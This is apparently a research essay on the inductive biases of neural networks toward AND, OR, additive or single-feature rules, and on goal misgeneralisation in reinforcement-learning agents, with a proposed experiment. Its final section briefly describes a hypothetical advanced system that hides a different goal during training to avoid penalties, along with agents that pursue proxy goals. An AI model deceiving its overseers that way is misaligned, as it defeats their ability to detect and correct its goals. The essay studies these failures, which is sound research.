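When the examples are balanced and a feature's presence is coded as 1, either feature alone is enough for a yes, so the unit computes OR. Once negatives outnumber positives by more than two to one, a yes requires both features, so the unit computes AND. However, the unit gives less extreme probabilities on the examples that distinguish OR from AND. A score of 0.35 corresponds to a 59% probability of yes, while the probability for a yellow line approaches 100%.

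The coding matters because when a feature is 0, it adds nothing to the score and its weight doesn't change. In 0/1 coding, a yellow gem shares a 1 with yellow lines but only a 0 with red gems, so training on yellow lines affects its score more. In ±1 coding, a feature that two objects both lack counts as much as one they both have.

These formulas come from a calculation for a toy case, not an experiment. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that gradient descent with this loss gradually turns the weights towards the maximum-margin solution, the one that separates the examples by the widest gap for weights of a given size. Here that solution gives a yellow gem a score of exactly 0, so the answer depends on a small remainder that stays finite while the other scores grow. The paper's theorem about this remainder gives the same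 two formulas.

The result depends on the starting weights and on how the features are coded. If the two weights start out unequal, training never changes the difference between them. In ±1 coding with balanced examples, any starting difference makes the unit follow the feature with the larger weight. In 0/1 coding, this happens only if the difference exceeds 0.69.

The scale of the features matters even more. If yellow has the values 0 and 2 while line has 0 and 1, yellow's weight grows twice as fast and multiplies a number twice as large, so yellow contributes four times as much as line. After enough training, yellow alone determines the unit's output.

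Changing the loss can remove the preference. The squared loss, with targets of 1 for yes and −1 for no, gives a tie in all three codings whatever the share of positives, because training stops once the unit hits both targets exactly. Soudry and colleagues also note that Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, has a different bias.

### More than two features

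With more features, the same unit tends towards a majority vote, which is neither AND nor OR. Suppose n features always occur together and have the same scale. Their weights stay equal, and the maximum-margin solution gives an input with k of the features a score proportional to 2k/n − 1. This is positive if k is more than half of n and negative if it is less. With ten features, the unit eventually accepts any input with at least six and rejects any with at most four.

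The share of positives determines the outcome only for examples with exactly half of the features. For these examples, the score tends to ½ ln((n/2 + 1)p₁/p₀) in 0/1 coding with 1 for presence, and again to ½ ln(p₁/p₀) in ±1 coding. With two features, every separating example has exactly half of them, which is why the share of positives mattered so much in that case.

A majority vote may take a long time to emerge. With balanced examples and features coded as 1 when present, the first training step raises all ten weights but leaves c at zero, because the updates from positive and negative examples cancel. The unit then computes OR, since any single feature is enough for it to accept an input. As c falls, the unit requires more features. It still accepts inputs with four of the ten until it assigns a probability of about 97% to the correct label on negative examples and more than 99% on positive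 ones. Developers who stop training as soon as every example is on the correct side of the threshold may therefore get a much broader rule than a majority vote.

*Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extends the maximum-margin result to linear networks of any depth, which have several layers but no nonlinear units such as ReLUs. It also shows that the result fails for losses that shrink too slowly as the score grows. With such a loss, the unit might require more or less than half of the features.

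### Why symmetric training can't prefer AND

The tie between AND and OR in ±1 coding also holds for networks with more than one unit. By De Morgan's law, random networks with this coding compute AND and OR equally often, and training preserves this symmetry.

The main result needed here comes from *On the non-universality of deep learning* (Abbe and Boix-Adserà, 2022). It applies to networks where every input feeds into every first-layer unit and nowhere else, and where the first-layer weights start as independent draws from one distribution that is symmetric around zero. If we flip the sign of an input or reorder the inputs throughout the data, gradient descent produces correspondingly changed networks with the same probabilities as before.

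To see why, suppose two networks start with opposite weights for yellow but are otherwise identical, and the second trains on data in which the sign of yellow is flipped. Both networks make the same errors, so their weights for yellow change by equal and opposite amounts, and the networks remain mirror images after each step. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) shows that the argument also covers Adam and common penalties on large weights.

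If yes and no are also swapped, the final layer must again be equally likely to start with positive or negative values, and the loss must treat the two labels alike.

The 24 labelled boxes that people sorted fit both a conjunction and a disjunction. If each pair of symbols is coded as ±1, flipping every input and swapping the labels turns each kind of rule into the other, as before. Exchanging the two inputs used in the conjunction with the two used in the disjunction then restores the original training set, but the conjunctive rule has become the disjunctive rule. Across many random starts, a network that meets these conditions must therefore learn the two rules equally often, whatever its depth, whereas people strongly preferred the conjunction. The equal split follows from the symmetry, and apparently nobody has tested it by training networks on the boxes.

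A network could learn the two rules equally often and still usually learn neither. A single unit that adds up the four relevant inputs classifies all 24 boxes correctly, and this is also the maximum-margin solution. Of the 40 separating boxes, it accepts eight, rejects eight and leaves 24 exactly at the threshold, so it matches neither rule.

Something must break the symmetry to produce a systematic preference. Possible causes are 0/1 coding, unequal numbers of positive and negative examples, an output bias term that starts above or below zero, and a loss that penalises one kind of error more than the other. Squared loss with targets of 1 and 0 can also break the symmetry, because a network whose outputs start near 0 is already close to one target.

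The architecture can also break the symmetry. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, don't treat all input orders alike. The argument for the boxes swaps inputs, so it requires a network that treats all orders alike. The argument for yellow lines and red gems doesn't have this requirement.

In extremely wide networks, even individual runs may have to end in a tie between color and shape. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar, 2026) studies two-layer networks trained with squared loss, a penalty on large weights and a little random noise. In the limit of infinite width, and with a smoothed version of the ReLU, training converges to a single function regardless of the starting weights. If the training data are balanced between yellow lines and red gems, with features coded as ±1, reversing both features must reverse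 the sign of that function's score. The function must also treat yellow and line alike, so it must give a yellow gem a score of exactly 0.

Liang and colleagues study networks that learn features. They prove that the hidden units end up pointing in at most 2D − 1 different directions, where D is the number of ways a flat boundary can divide the training inputs. Two inputs can be divided in four ways, so even in an infinitely wide network, the hidden units would point in at most seven directions.

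### A bias towards low degree

How a network fills in missing rows of a truth table may also depend on polynomial degree. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* proposed that networks are biased towards low-degree functions in a simple case where one feature has the same value in every training example. A function that omits this feature has a lower degree than one that multiplies the rest by it, so the network should ignore the feature. On this account, a network trained only on shiny objects should not learn to require shininess.

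Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, extended the idea to any set of missing rows. They write each function as a polynomial in ±1 coding and add up the squares of its coefficients separately for each degree. The function with the smallest total at the highest degree wins, and lower degrees decide only if there is a tie. Abbe and colleagues call the winner among all functions that fit the training examples the minimum-degree interpolator, and they show that it is always unique. Four candidates for yellow lines and red gems have these totals:

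| Function | Degree 2 | Degree 1 | Degree 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| A OR B | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (a + b)/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

The average of the two features is selected over a single feature because two coefficients of 1/2 have a smaller sum of squares than one coefficient of 1. It gives a yellow gem a score of 0, which is a tie, as the single unit does in ±1 coding with balanced examples. A preference for low degree therefore favours an additive rule over both AND and OR, but doesn't favour AND over OR or OR over AND.

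The theory makes a sharper prediction when training includes both kinds of object that have only one feature. Abbe and colleagues trained networks on the product of two bits but never showed them the case where both were −1. If we read 1 as "present" and "yes", the three remaining cases fit both AND and the product itself, which is the rule "both or neither". The minimum-degree interpolator is x₀ + x₁ − 1, which scores the missing case −3, a "no", as AND does. Transformers with 15 input bits learned almost exactly this function. Flipping all the bits and labels would turn this into a result favoring OR over exclusive or, so it isn't evidence for a bias toward AND over OR.

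Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) report the same failure in *Making Transformers Logical*. In five runs, ordinary transformers got every training example of this kind right and every unseen case wrong. When they added an adjustable mask that encouraged the network to combine the two relevant bits, accuracy on the unseen cases rose to 100%. Building the same pattern into the starting weights didn't help, because training erased it. The low-degree bias therefore isn't inevitable, but the mask's designers had to know in advance which inputs belonged together.

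Abbe and colleagues explain the bias with random features models, in which the hidden layer keeps its random weights and only the output weights are trained. With d inputs, the squared strength of a degree-k term in the hidden units is typically proportional to 1/dᵏ. Fitting a function of higher degree therefore takes larger output weights, and gradient descent from zero finds the fit with the smallest weights. They prove that, when the function depends on only a few of the inputs, such models learn the minimum-degree interpolator as d grows. They also have proofs for some linear networks, but the evidence for transformers is experimental.

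The bias is weaker in some other networks. An ordinary network with four hidden layers learned a mixture of the minimum-degree function and the original one, and high learning rates can increase the share of the original. The bias can also weaken or disappear when almost all the inputs are relevant. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) gives an example where the minimum-degree account makes the wrong prediction for transformers. It conjectures instead that transformers learn the function with the shortest program in RASP-L, a programming language built around operations that transformers perform easily. According to Abbe and colleagues, the target in that example was the AND of all the inputs. They regard such failures as boundary cases, since adding irrelevant inputs usually restores the bias. A small experiment with only two inputs, both relevant, would be one of these boundary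 cases.

Causal attention is another important exception, since language models commonly use it. It lets each position in a sequence use information only from itself and earlier positions. Abbe and colleagues trained transformers with causal attention on the product of two bits while holding one of them at 1. When the transformers had no explicit information about position, the coefficient of the product was 0.55 if the first bit in the sequence was constant and −0.02 if the second was. The minimum-degree account predicts 0 in both cases. Adding position information reduced the 0.55 to 0.17. The order in which features appear in a text might therefore affect whether a language model learns to require both.

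### Adding up familiar combinations

A third approach uses kernel models, which score a new input by measuring its similarity to every training example and adding up the similarities, each multiplied by a learned weight. Networks that are very wide or start with large weights behave approximately like kernel models, because their hidden units change little in training.

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, study kernel models in which the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share, such as a colour or a shape. ±1 coding meets this condition, but 0/1 coding does not, because two yellow lines have two 1s in common while two red gems have none. They prove that such a model can score a new input only by adding up values for the components, and combinations of components, that the input shares with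 some training example.

A yellow gem, which never appears in training, shares its colour with yellow lines and its shape with red gems. It is equally similar to both kinds of example, so with targets of 1 and −1 their contributions cancel and its score is 0, for any number of hidden layers. With n features that always occur together, an input with k of them matches the positive examples on k components and the negative examples on n − k. If similarity increases with the number of matches, the result is again a majority vote.

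The model can also store a value for the exact combination "yellow line". This value helps with yellow lines but has no effect on a yellow gem, so a network may represent a conjunction internally without applying a conjunctive rule to new objects. In one of Lippl and Stachenfeld's addition tasks, the stored combinations account for so much of the fit that the model's answers to new sums are only two thirds of the correct values, a side effect they call a memorization leak. Very deep random networks represent only whole combinations, so they act like lookup tables and barely generalize to new combinations.

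Lippl and Stachenfeld tested the theory on less artificial networks by training convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers on tasks built from pairs or triples of images. Adding up values for familiar combinations predicted the networks' responses well. In the convolutional networks, placing two digits closer together made the internal representation more conjunctive and shrank the answers to new sums further, as the theory predicts.

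The theory also predicted a failure on a task in which a context image indicated which of two other images determined the answer. The context alone was enough to predict two thirds of the training answers, and the networks relied on it so heavily that they did worse than chance on the combinations left out of training. Unequal correlations like this can make a network depart from a majority vote, even if every component is familiar.

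It is less certain that the theory extends to language models. In *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, Cheng and Lippl (2026) fine-tuned language models on rankings such as "A beats B" and "B beats C", with one exception that contradicted the order. The kernel theory predicts that a model will learn a rank for each item, store the exception separately, and make systematic errors on some new pairs. The language models extended the ranking to new pairs and made errors of the predicted kind. But fine-tuning starts from a model that already has rich features and may change them little, so these results don't show that the theory describes how those features formed. Lippl and Stachenfeld themselves warn that the theory's limits might not apply to other ways of learning, and that it gives no bounds on how far deep networks can depart from it.

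### Collecting cheap solutions

Besides small weights and similarity, the additive rule might also come from the order in which a network learns. The forum post *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* conjectures that gradient descent is greedy, first learning whatever reduces the loss most easily and then building on it. If so, two separate mechanisms with 10 parameters each should be much easier to find than a single mechanism that needs 20 parameters to be right at once, even if the two solutions are equally complex overall. When a task has two solutions of similar difficulty, the network should learn at least part of both. The post reports that a small network did so on images in which a digit and a pattern each indicated the same label.

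A second solution can be worth learning even if the first is already good. In the post's example, two methods each determine the answer for 90% of images and guess on the rest. If their hard cases are independent and the network adds their scores, it has to guess on only 1% of images, so the loss falls about tenfold. This argument applies only when the methods are imperfect, whereas yellow lines or red gems alone are enough to classify every example. Under squared loss, once the network fits the data exactly with one feature, learning the other can't reduce the loss. Under logistic loss, a second feature can always reduce the loss further by making the scores larger.

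The conjecture leaves open whether one feature will be enough for the network to accept an object. Suppose one mechanism detects yellow and another detects lines. If each adds 1 when it finds its feature and nothing otherwise, and the threshold is low, say 0.5, the network computes OR. If each also subtracts 1 when its feature is absent, a yellow gem without lines scores 0 and is rejected. The network could therefore have two redundant mechanisms and still reject every object that has only one of the features.

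There is some evidence that networks keep such mechanisms apart. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) describes a network trained on coloured digits, with 32 units in its last hidden layer. When the researchers retrained only the output layer, once to read the digit and once to read the colour, the digit task relied on three units and the colour task on a different one. However, they penalised reliance on many units, and being able to read a feature from a unit doesn't show how much the original network used it.

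*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) offers more doubtful support. In a network trained on gene activity, disabling two features from the same biological pathway had only about 74% of the sum of their separate effects, and disabling three had 59%. The paper concludes that the features carry redundant copies of the same information and that the network doesn't combine them with anything like AND. But AND would also make the joint effect smaller than the sum. If a response needs both features, disabling either one abolishes it, and disabling both does no more. Under OR, disabling one feature would do nothing and disabling both would abolish the response, so the joint effect would be larger than the sum.

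One of the post's own results also conflicts with a purely greedy search, which should find mechanisms one at a time. In a network trained on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, mechanisms often appeared in pairs or triples. The experiments used small networks, so it is uncertain whether large models accumulate solutions in the same way.

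## Which features trained networks use when several would do

When several features fit the training data equally well, trained networks mostly rely on the one that is easiest to learn. When two features are about equally easy, some networks use both and add up the evidence. None of the experiments behind these findings tests whether networks prefer AND to OR when the features are equally easy, but the boxes that psychologists gave to people could be used to test this.

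### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the correct label in training, and availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from its input and use it. If yellow and line always occur together, they are equally predictive, so only availability can lead a network to rely on one more than the other.

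Networks can also prefer a feature that is more available, meaning easier to extract from the input, to one that is more predictive. Hermann and colleagues trained networks on inputs that combined two features. One predicted the correct label 90% of the time. The other was no more reliable but was larger in scale, so it had more effect on the input. When the two were equally reliable, the networks relied more on the larger one, and if it was large enough they preferred it even when it was less reliable. Similarly, when a convolutional network was trained on pictures of a coloured square and a bigger coloured circle, it relied too heavily on the circle's colour, even when the square's colour predicted the label better.

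A likely reason is that training changes a network in proportion to its remaining errors. Suppose a network first gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and soon reaches 99% by using an easy feature. Its error is then one fiftieth as large, so further training does little to develop a harder feature.

Hermann and colleagues also derived a formula for the trade-off between a feature's accuracy and its scale in very wide networks with one hidden ReLU layer. By this formula, a feature that is right 85% of the time outweighs one that is right 90% of the time if its scale is more than 1.24 times as large. A feature that is right 60% of the time needs about five times the scale to do the same. These figures are rough because the derivation relies on several approximations.

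The same analysis shows no effect of scale in linear networks. The two features in Hermann and colleagues' data sometimes disagreed, and those examples determine how much weight a linear model should give each feature, whatever its scale. Scale did matter in the earlier calculation, where a single unit follows yellow if yellow has twice the scale of line, because yellow and line never disagree in that training set and only scale distinguishes them.

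Some features are more available to a network than others even before training. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained convolutional networks on images in which colour and shape, or shape and texture, always went together. After training, they could read colour from the networks' internal activity much more accurately than shape, and shape more accurately than texture. The order was the same before training. In some layers, training made the less readable feature harder to read than before. A network doesn't necessarily use every feature that can be read from its activity, but it can hardly use one that its later layers have lost.

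*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that features that correlated more strongly with the correct label also had higher measured availability, so the two properties aren't fully independent.

### When every feature is perfectly reliable

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on images of simple objects whose colour, size, shape and orientation all indicated the same one of three labels. They then tested the networks on images in which these features indicated different labels. A fully connected network and a vision transformer classified by colour almost every time. A convolutional network also classified mainly by colour, though size, shape and orientation had some influence. When colour no longer reliably indicated the label in training, size became the dominant feature.

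The researchers measured each feature's complexity by looking for the smallest convolutional network that could learn it. Colour took about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, while 273,000 were not enough for orientation. This ranking matches the networks' order of preference. But because the measure uses the same type of network, the result shows that networks prefer features they can easily learn, not that they prefer features that are simple in some independent sense.

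These results are evidence against a majority vote. If the features had equal weight, the others would have outvoted colour whenever they agreed on a different label. The results on photographs of faces are less clear. Ethnicity had the most influence, followed by gender and then age, but none of the three fully explained the networks' answers. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks used another, unlabelled feature. A majority vote could also produce this pattern, because with three independent features and two labels, the vote agrees with each feature only 75% of the time.

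Networks may combine features when the difference in difficulty is smaller. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* describes a network trained on images whose digit and pattern gave the same label. The two tasks were about equally complex, and the network learned both at similar rates. One part of the network read digits and another read patterns, and the network added their scores to reach an answer. The researchers could disable the pattern part by shifting the trained weights, while leaving the digit part almost intact. The loss on the combined images then rose, but only to about a tenth of the loss on patterns alone. If the network had required both parts to agree, disabling one should have raised the loss much more.

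Which features a network uses also depends on the type of network. In *A Neural Anisotropic View of Underspecification in Deep Learning*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Modas and colleagues (2021) gave networks images with two channels, each containing a faint signal that was enough on its own to determine the label. A fully connected network used both channels and gave more weight to the stronger signal, as an additive rule would. Convolutional networks often used one channel and ignored the other. Which one they used depended on how well each signal lined up with the directions to which untrained networks of that type are most sensitive.

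In a second experiment, the networks could use either a signal that a linear rule could detect or ordinary colour photographs. The fully connected network always used the linear signal. The convolutional networks used the photographs if the signal lay in a direction they were insensitive to, even though this made them less accurate on new images. A feature that is simple to describe can therefore be hard for a particular network to learn. This may help explain why Brown and Young's agents usually relied more on shape than on colour, although networks trained on Scimeca and colleagues' images clearly relied most on colour.

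In the experiments with three or ten labels, the networks had to choose one class for every image. A strict conjunction would assign an image with conflicting features to none of the classes, so these experiments can't show whether a network learned AND or OR. The networks' answers show which feature has more weight, but not whether one feature would be enough for a yes.

### Using more features than necessary

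Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, come closer to testing logical rules. They separate a preference for one feature over another from a tendency to use every feature available. In their example, every object called a dax is green and every object called a fep is purple, and a learner must classify a green circle after seeing one of three training sets. The last column of the table gives results from a version with film reviews, in which sentiment replaces colour and the word "film" replaces the circle.

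| Training set | Daxes | Feps | Film reviews classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamonds | purple circles | 19.7% |
| Zero shot | green diamonds | purple diamonds | 84% |
| Partial exposure | green diamonds | purple diamonds and purple circles | 30.1% |

The cue-conflict set has the same structure as the yellow lines and red gems. The rules "green", "diamond", "green AND diamond" and "green OR diamond" all fit it. The green circle is a dax under "green" and "green OR diamond", and a fep under "diamond" and "green AND diamond". Dasgupta and colleagues didn't test the purple diamond, the other example that separates the rules, so this condition can't show which rule the network learned. On film reviews, the network followed the word "film" instead of the sentiment about 80% of the time, which shows that the word was much easier to learn than the sentiment.

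Partial exposure is more informative because only two rules fit it, "green" and "green AND diamond". At 30.1%, the network usually answered as the conjunction would, putting a review in the first class only if it had the right sentiment and did not contain "film", although sentiment alone was enough to classify the training reviews. When no training review contained "film", the network correctly classified 84% of the new reviews that did.

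This is a preference for a conjunction over a single feature, but not for AND over OR, because the rule "green AND diamond" for daxes is the same as "purple OR circle" for feps. The word "film" was also easier to learn than sentiment, and every training review that contained it belonged to the second class. The network may have relied on the word mainly for reviews whose sentiment was unclear.

But unequal difficulty doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Dasgupta and colleagues trained convolutional networks on six pairs of features in photographs of faces, such as having an open mouth and wearing lipstick. Partial exposure still led to more errors than zero shot after they allowed for differences in difficulty. Removing training examples could therefore improve the results. A small network trained to recognise men without seeing any blond men classified 60% of blond men correctly, and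 75% when the researchers also removed the blond women from its training set.

Correlation between the features doesn't explain the effect either. The effect disappeared in a control condition where the features were just as strongly correlated but a quarter of the examples in one class had the combination missing from the other training sets. We would expect this if the networks had been using a conjunction, because those examples contradict it.

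In a simpler task with two numerical features of equal difficulty, linear models did equally well in the partial-exposure and zero-shot conditions, so they followed the single feature. Models that classify by similarity to the training examples did much worse in the partial-exposure condition. ReLU networks fell in between, and wider ones were more like the similarity-based models. All the models were at chance on average in the cue-conflict condition. An additive rule with equal weights would produce this result, but so would a mixture of runs in which some followed one feature and some followed the other.

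The results for partial exposure are a problem for the theory that networks choose functions of low polynomial degree. "Green" has a lower degree than "green AND diamond", so the theory predicts that a network will ignore shape. The film-review network and the face networks evidently used the second feature. However, their inputs were words and pixels, so the theory may still hold when the inputs are the features themselves, encoded as bits.

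### Difficult and noisy features

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, used strings of bits to control predictivity and availability separately. Each feature is the parity of half its bits, meaning whether an odd number of them are 1. A network must learn which half counts, so features with more bits are less available. Paren lowered a feature's predictivity by making it sometimes give the wrong label.

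On datasets with a single feature, transformers handled unreliable features better than multilayer perceptrons (ordinary fully connected networks), but handled long features worse. Paren then combined an eight-bit feature that was right 85% of the time with another feature of 6 to 12 bits. With at least 80,000 training examples, both types of network learned to use the more predictive feature in every case. Networks therefore don't always use the more available feature, at least when there are many examples on which the features disagree.

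A harder dataset contained five features that were each right 60% of the time and a sixth that was always right. With 8,000 training examples, both types of network generally failed to use the perfect feature if it had ten or more bits. They still fitted almost all the training examples, presumably by memorising many of them. But when the weak features had only two bits each, the networks learned perfect features of up to 12 bits. This is surprising if easier features are always more distracting, though the shorter weak features also left fewer irrelevant bits to search through.

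When Paren supplied an endless stream of new examples instead, the multilayer perceptrons improved but the transformers often got worse. This looks like a stronger bias toward easy features, but slow learning may be part of the cause. In a shorter run on new examples, the transformer failed to learn a single perfectly reliable feature of 12 or more bits, even with no easier feature present. The transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters as the multilayer perceptrons and used different training settings, so it is hard to attribute the difference to architecture alone.

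Noise in the inputs can also lead a network to a simpler rule. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) flipped some of the input bits at random but kept the labels for the original bits. For all 3,200 random functions of a few bits that they tried, the best rule for noisy inputs had an average sensitivity no higher than that of the true function. Transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy inputs but typically failed to learn the true function.

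This alone doesn't demonstrate a simplicity bias, because the less sensitive rule was often more accurate on the noisy data. So Peters and colleagues constructed a function for which a much less sensitive rule was almost exactly as accurate. The transformers learned the less sensitive rule. LSTMs, an older type of sequence network, also failed to learn the true function, but they memorised the training data instead. Transformers could learn the true function if the researchers rewarded sensitivity during training, but only if the reward was about the right strength.

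AND and OR have the same average sensitivity, so this bias doesn't favour either. But noise can make both harder to learn than a single-feature rule. Suppose all four combinations of two features are equally common and noise flips each feature with probability p. If both features appear to be present, the chance that both really are is (1 − p)². Once p exceeds 29%, this chance falls below 50%, and the best guess is always "no" under AND and always "yes" under OR. For an AND of ten features, the threshold is only 7%. A single-feature rule remains the best guess for any p below 50%, as does the majority rule on an odd number of features.

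Noise would also add separating examples to an ambiguous training set. If it sometimes changed the apparent colour or shape of yellow lines and red gems, some would look like yellow gems or red lines. With equal numbers of yes and no examples, half of these would be labelled yes. Yellow and line would then be equally good evidence, and the best rule would add the evidence from both.

### A direct test of AND against OR

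Networks can learn both AND and OR rules when the training data fit only one of them. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained small networks on formulas made of ANDs and ORs, then worked out from the weights how the networks computed the answers. Hidden units often computed a graded version of AND, adding two inputs and outputting 0 unless the sum was large enough. One network learned an AND of several ORs by applying De Morgan's law, so that its hidden units could again compute ANDs. This suggests that AND may be a convenient building block for ReLU units, but it doesn't show which rule a network would learn if both fit the data.

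The boxes used by Abriola and colleagues could show which rule networks learn when two fit the training data. Their 24 labelled boxes fit both a disjunction (circle or plus sign) and a conjunction (arrow and question mark), which disagree on the other 40. Each feature would be a single input on the same scale, so none would be easier to detect than another. Researchers could train a few hundred small networks from different random weights and have each classify all 40 boxes. With about 200 runs, they would have about a four in five chance of distinguishing a 60 to 40 split between the rules from an even split.

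They should repeat the experiment in ±1 coding and 0/1 coding, and with positive examples making up, say, 20%, 50% and 80% of training. They could change the balance by repeating examples, which leaves the set of rules that fit unchanged. The accounts of learning make different predictions:

| Account | ±1 coding, balanced | 0/1 coding (1 = named symbol), balanced | Effect of repeating negative examples |
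|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing random weights until they fit | AND and OR equally often | Probably more OR | None |
| Gradient training of a single unit | 24 boxes undecided | Agrees with OR on 32 of 40 boxes | In ±1 coding, more boxes rejected |
| Lowest polynomial degree | All 40 boxes undecided | No clear prediction | None |
| A preference like people's | Mostly AND | Mostly AND | Still mostly AND |

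The predictions for a single unit follow from the maximum-margin solution, which in ±1 coding puts 24 boxes exactly at the threshold. Extra negative examples should shift at least 16 of those 24 towards a "no" answer.

In 0/1 coding, the unit's weights approach values in proportion to 7 for the circle and the plus sign and 3 for the arrow and the question mark, with a threshold of 8. A circle and an arrow together score 10, so the unit accepts the box, but an arrow and a question mark score only 6. The unit therefore leans towards the disjunction, whereas most people chose the conjunction. If the coding is swapped so that 1 stands for the other symbol in each pair, the unit instead agrees with the conjunction on 32 of the 40 boxes.

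The low-degree account predicts a different kind of tie. The lowest-degree function that fits the 24 examples is the average of the two rules. Since the rules disagree on the other 40 boxes, the average scores each of them 0. Real networks would have to break these ties somehow, so researchers should record the scores as well as the answers.

Symmetric training of fully connected networks can't favour AND overall, so a preference for AND like people's is more likely to appear in transformers with causal attention, where the order of the inputs matters. Researchers would need to vary the positions of the four relevant symbols, because an effect of position could otherwise look like a preference for AND.

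No single symbol is enough to classify the 24 boxes, so this test excludes single-feature rules. A second training set of yellow lines and red gems would allow them, and the yellow gem and the red line would be the tests. Researchers could then gradually make yellow easier to detect than line and see how large the difference must be before most networks ignore shape.

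## From a preference among rules to a prediction about goals

Training small networks on the boxes would show which rules they prefer. Turning that preference into a forecast of what an agent will pursue takes a longer argument:

1. Several goals earn the same reward in training.
2. A goal works like a rule over the features of outcomes, so it can be conjunctive, disjunctive, single-feature or additive.
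3. Learners prefer some of these forms to others.
4. That preference carries over from small Boolean tasks to the features that agents learn in reinforcement learning.
5. Developers can therefore predict the form of the proxy goal.

The evidence supports a weaker conclusion. In the mazes where researchers have measured goals most thoroughly, agents valued objects roughly as a weighted sum of their features. The weights determine whether one feature is enough for an agent to value an object, but working them out took data from hundreds of similar agents.

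### Training that leaves the goal open

Friedl and colleagues define ambiguity in terms of policies. A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation, and is optimal for a goal if no other policy does better on that goal on average. Let U be the goal that training rewards, Ũ another goal, and S the set of conditions available in training. The environment is ambiguous between U and Ũ if the two goals have the same optimal policies under every condition in S.

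A goal Ũ diverges substantially from a goal U if, under some condition in training or outside it, every optimal policy for Ũ does very badly on U. An agent misgeneralises if it is optimal for U throughout training but, under new conditions, is optimal for some other goal and does very badly on U.

Suppose every training maze contains one yellow line and nothing else, and U assigns 1 to reaching a yellow line. Assigning 1 to reaching anything yellow, any line, or anything with either feature would reward exactly the same moves, so the environment is ambiguous between all four goals. It is also ambiguous between them and "reach any object", because these mazes contain no negative examples, such as red gems. Brown and Young trained 108 of their agents with a single object in each maze, and those agents still left most other kinds of object alone, so inductive bias evidently ruled out "reach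 any object" even though the rewards were consistent with it.

The same ambiguity can arise in more practical tasks. Friedl and colleagues consider a system that learns to judge code from an engineer's labels, all of which happen to be correct. Giving the true answer and giving the engineer's answer are both optimal in training, and they differ only on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) imagine two very advanced systems, one that does what its designers intend and another that has a different goal but behaves identically in training because it predicts that revealing this goal would bring a penalty.

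The deceptive system illustrates the ambiguity but is also a problem for the rest of the argument. It behaves well only to avoid a penalty, so its goal needn't involve any of the features that training rewarded. A preference among rules over those features would not predict its goal.

A more common difficulty is that the proxy earns slightly less reward than the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with keys and chests, and rewarded it only for opening chests, each of which used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up a key was nearly always worthwhile. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the icons in the corner of the screen that only showed the keys it was carrying.

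An agent whose only goal was to collect keys could ignore the chests and earn no reward, so "collect keys" and "open chests" don't have the same optimal policies, and the formal definition excludes this case. Exact ambiguity is sufficient for Friedl and colleagues' theorem, but agents can learn the wrong goal without it. It is safer to say that several goals earn nearly the same reward. But if agents can learn goals that fit their training imperfectly, then counting only the rules that fit perfectly, as we did for yellow lines and red gems, leaves out some candidates.

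### What each goal would look like

If a goal sorts outcomes the way a rule sorts objects, different forms of goal lead to different behaviour. The table shows what we would expect from an agent that learned to reach yellow lines and then meets a yellow gem, a red line, or one of each.

| Goal | Yellow gem alone | Red line alone | Gem and line in different places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow AND line | no target | no target | no target |
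| Yellow OR line | goes to the gem | goes to the line | goes to whichever is easier to reach |
| Yellow | goes to the gem | no target | goes to the gem |
| Line | no target | goes to the line | goes to the line |
| Additive | goes to the gem if yellow's weight exceeds the threshold | goes to the line if line's weight exceeds the threshold | goes to the object with the heavier feature, allowing for distance, if that weight exceeds the threshold |

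An agent with no target will probably look inactive or lost. In the table's other cases, the agent will look competent even if it is heading to the wrong place. If the developers wanted yellow objects, an agent that requires both features fails by ignoring the yellow gem, and an agent that follows shape fails by heading for the red line. If they wanted only yellow lines, requiring both features is correct, and an agent with any of the other goals can pursue the wrong object.

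Doing nothing is usually a less harmful failure than pursuing the wrong goal. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares an agent's results with the value people would get without deploying it. Results below this level are detrimental, while results above it are at worst suboptimal. An agent that does nothing should end up near this level, but one that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can fall far below it.

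Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a partner that knew the order. When they replaced the partner with one that used a wrong order, the agent kept following and accumulated penalties, even though it could observe them. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. Inaction can still do harm if people rely on the agent. For example, an alarm that sounds only when a fault shows two familiar signs together may be worse than no alarm if engineers have stopped checking for themselves.

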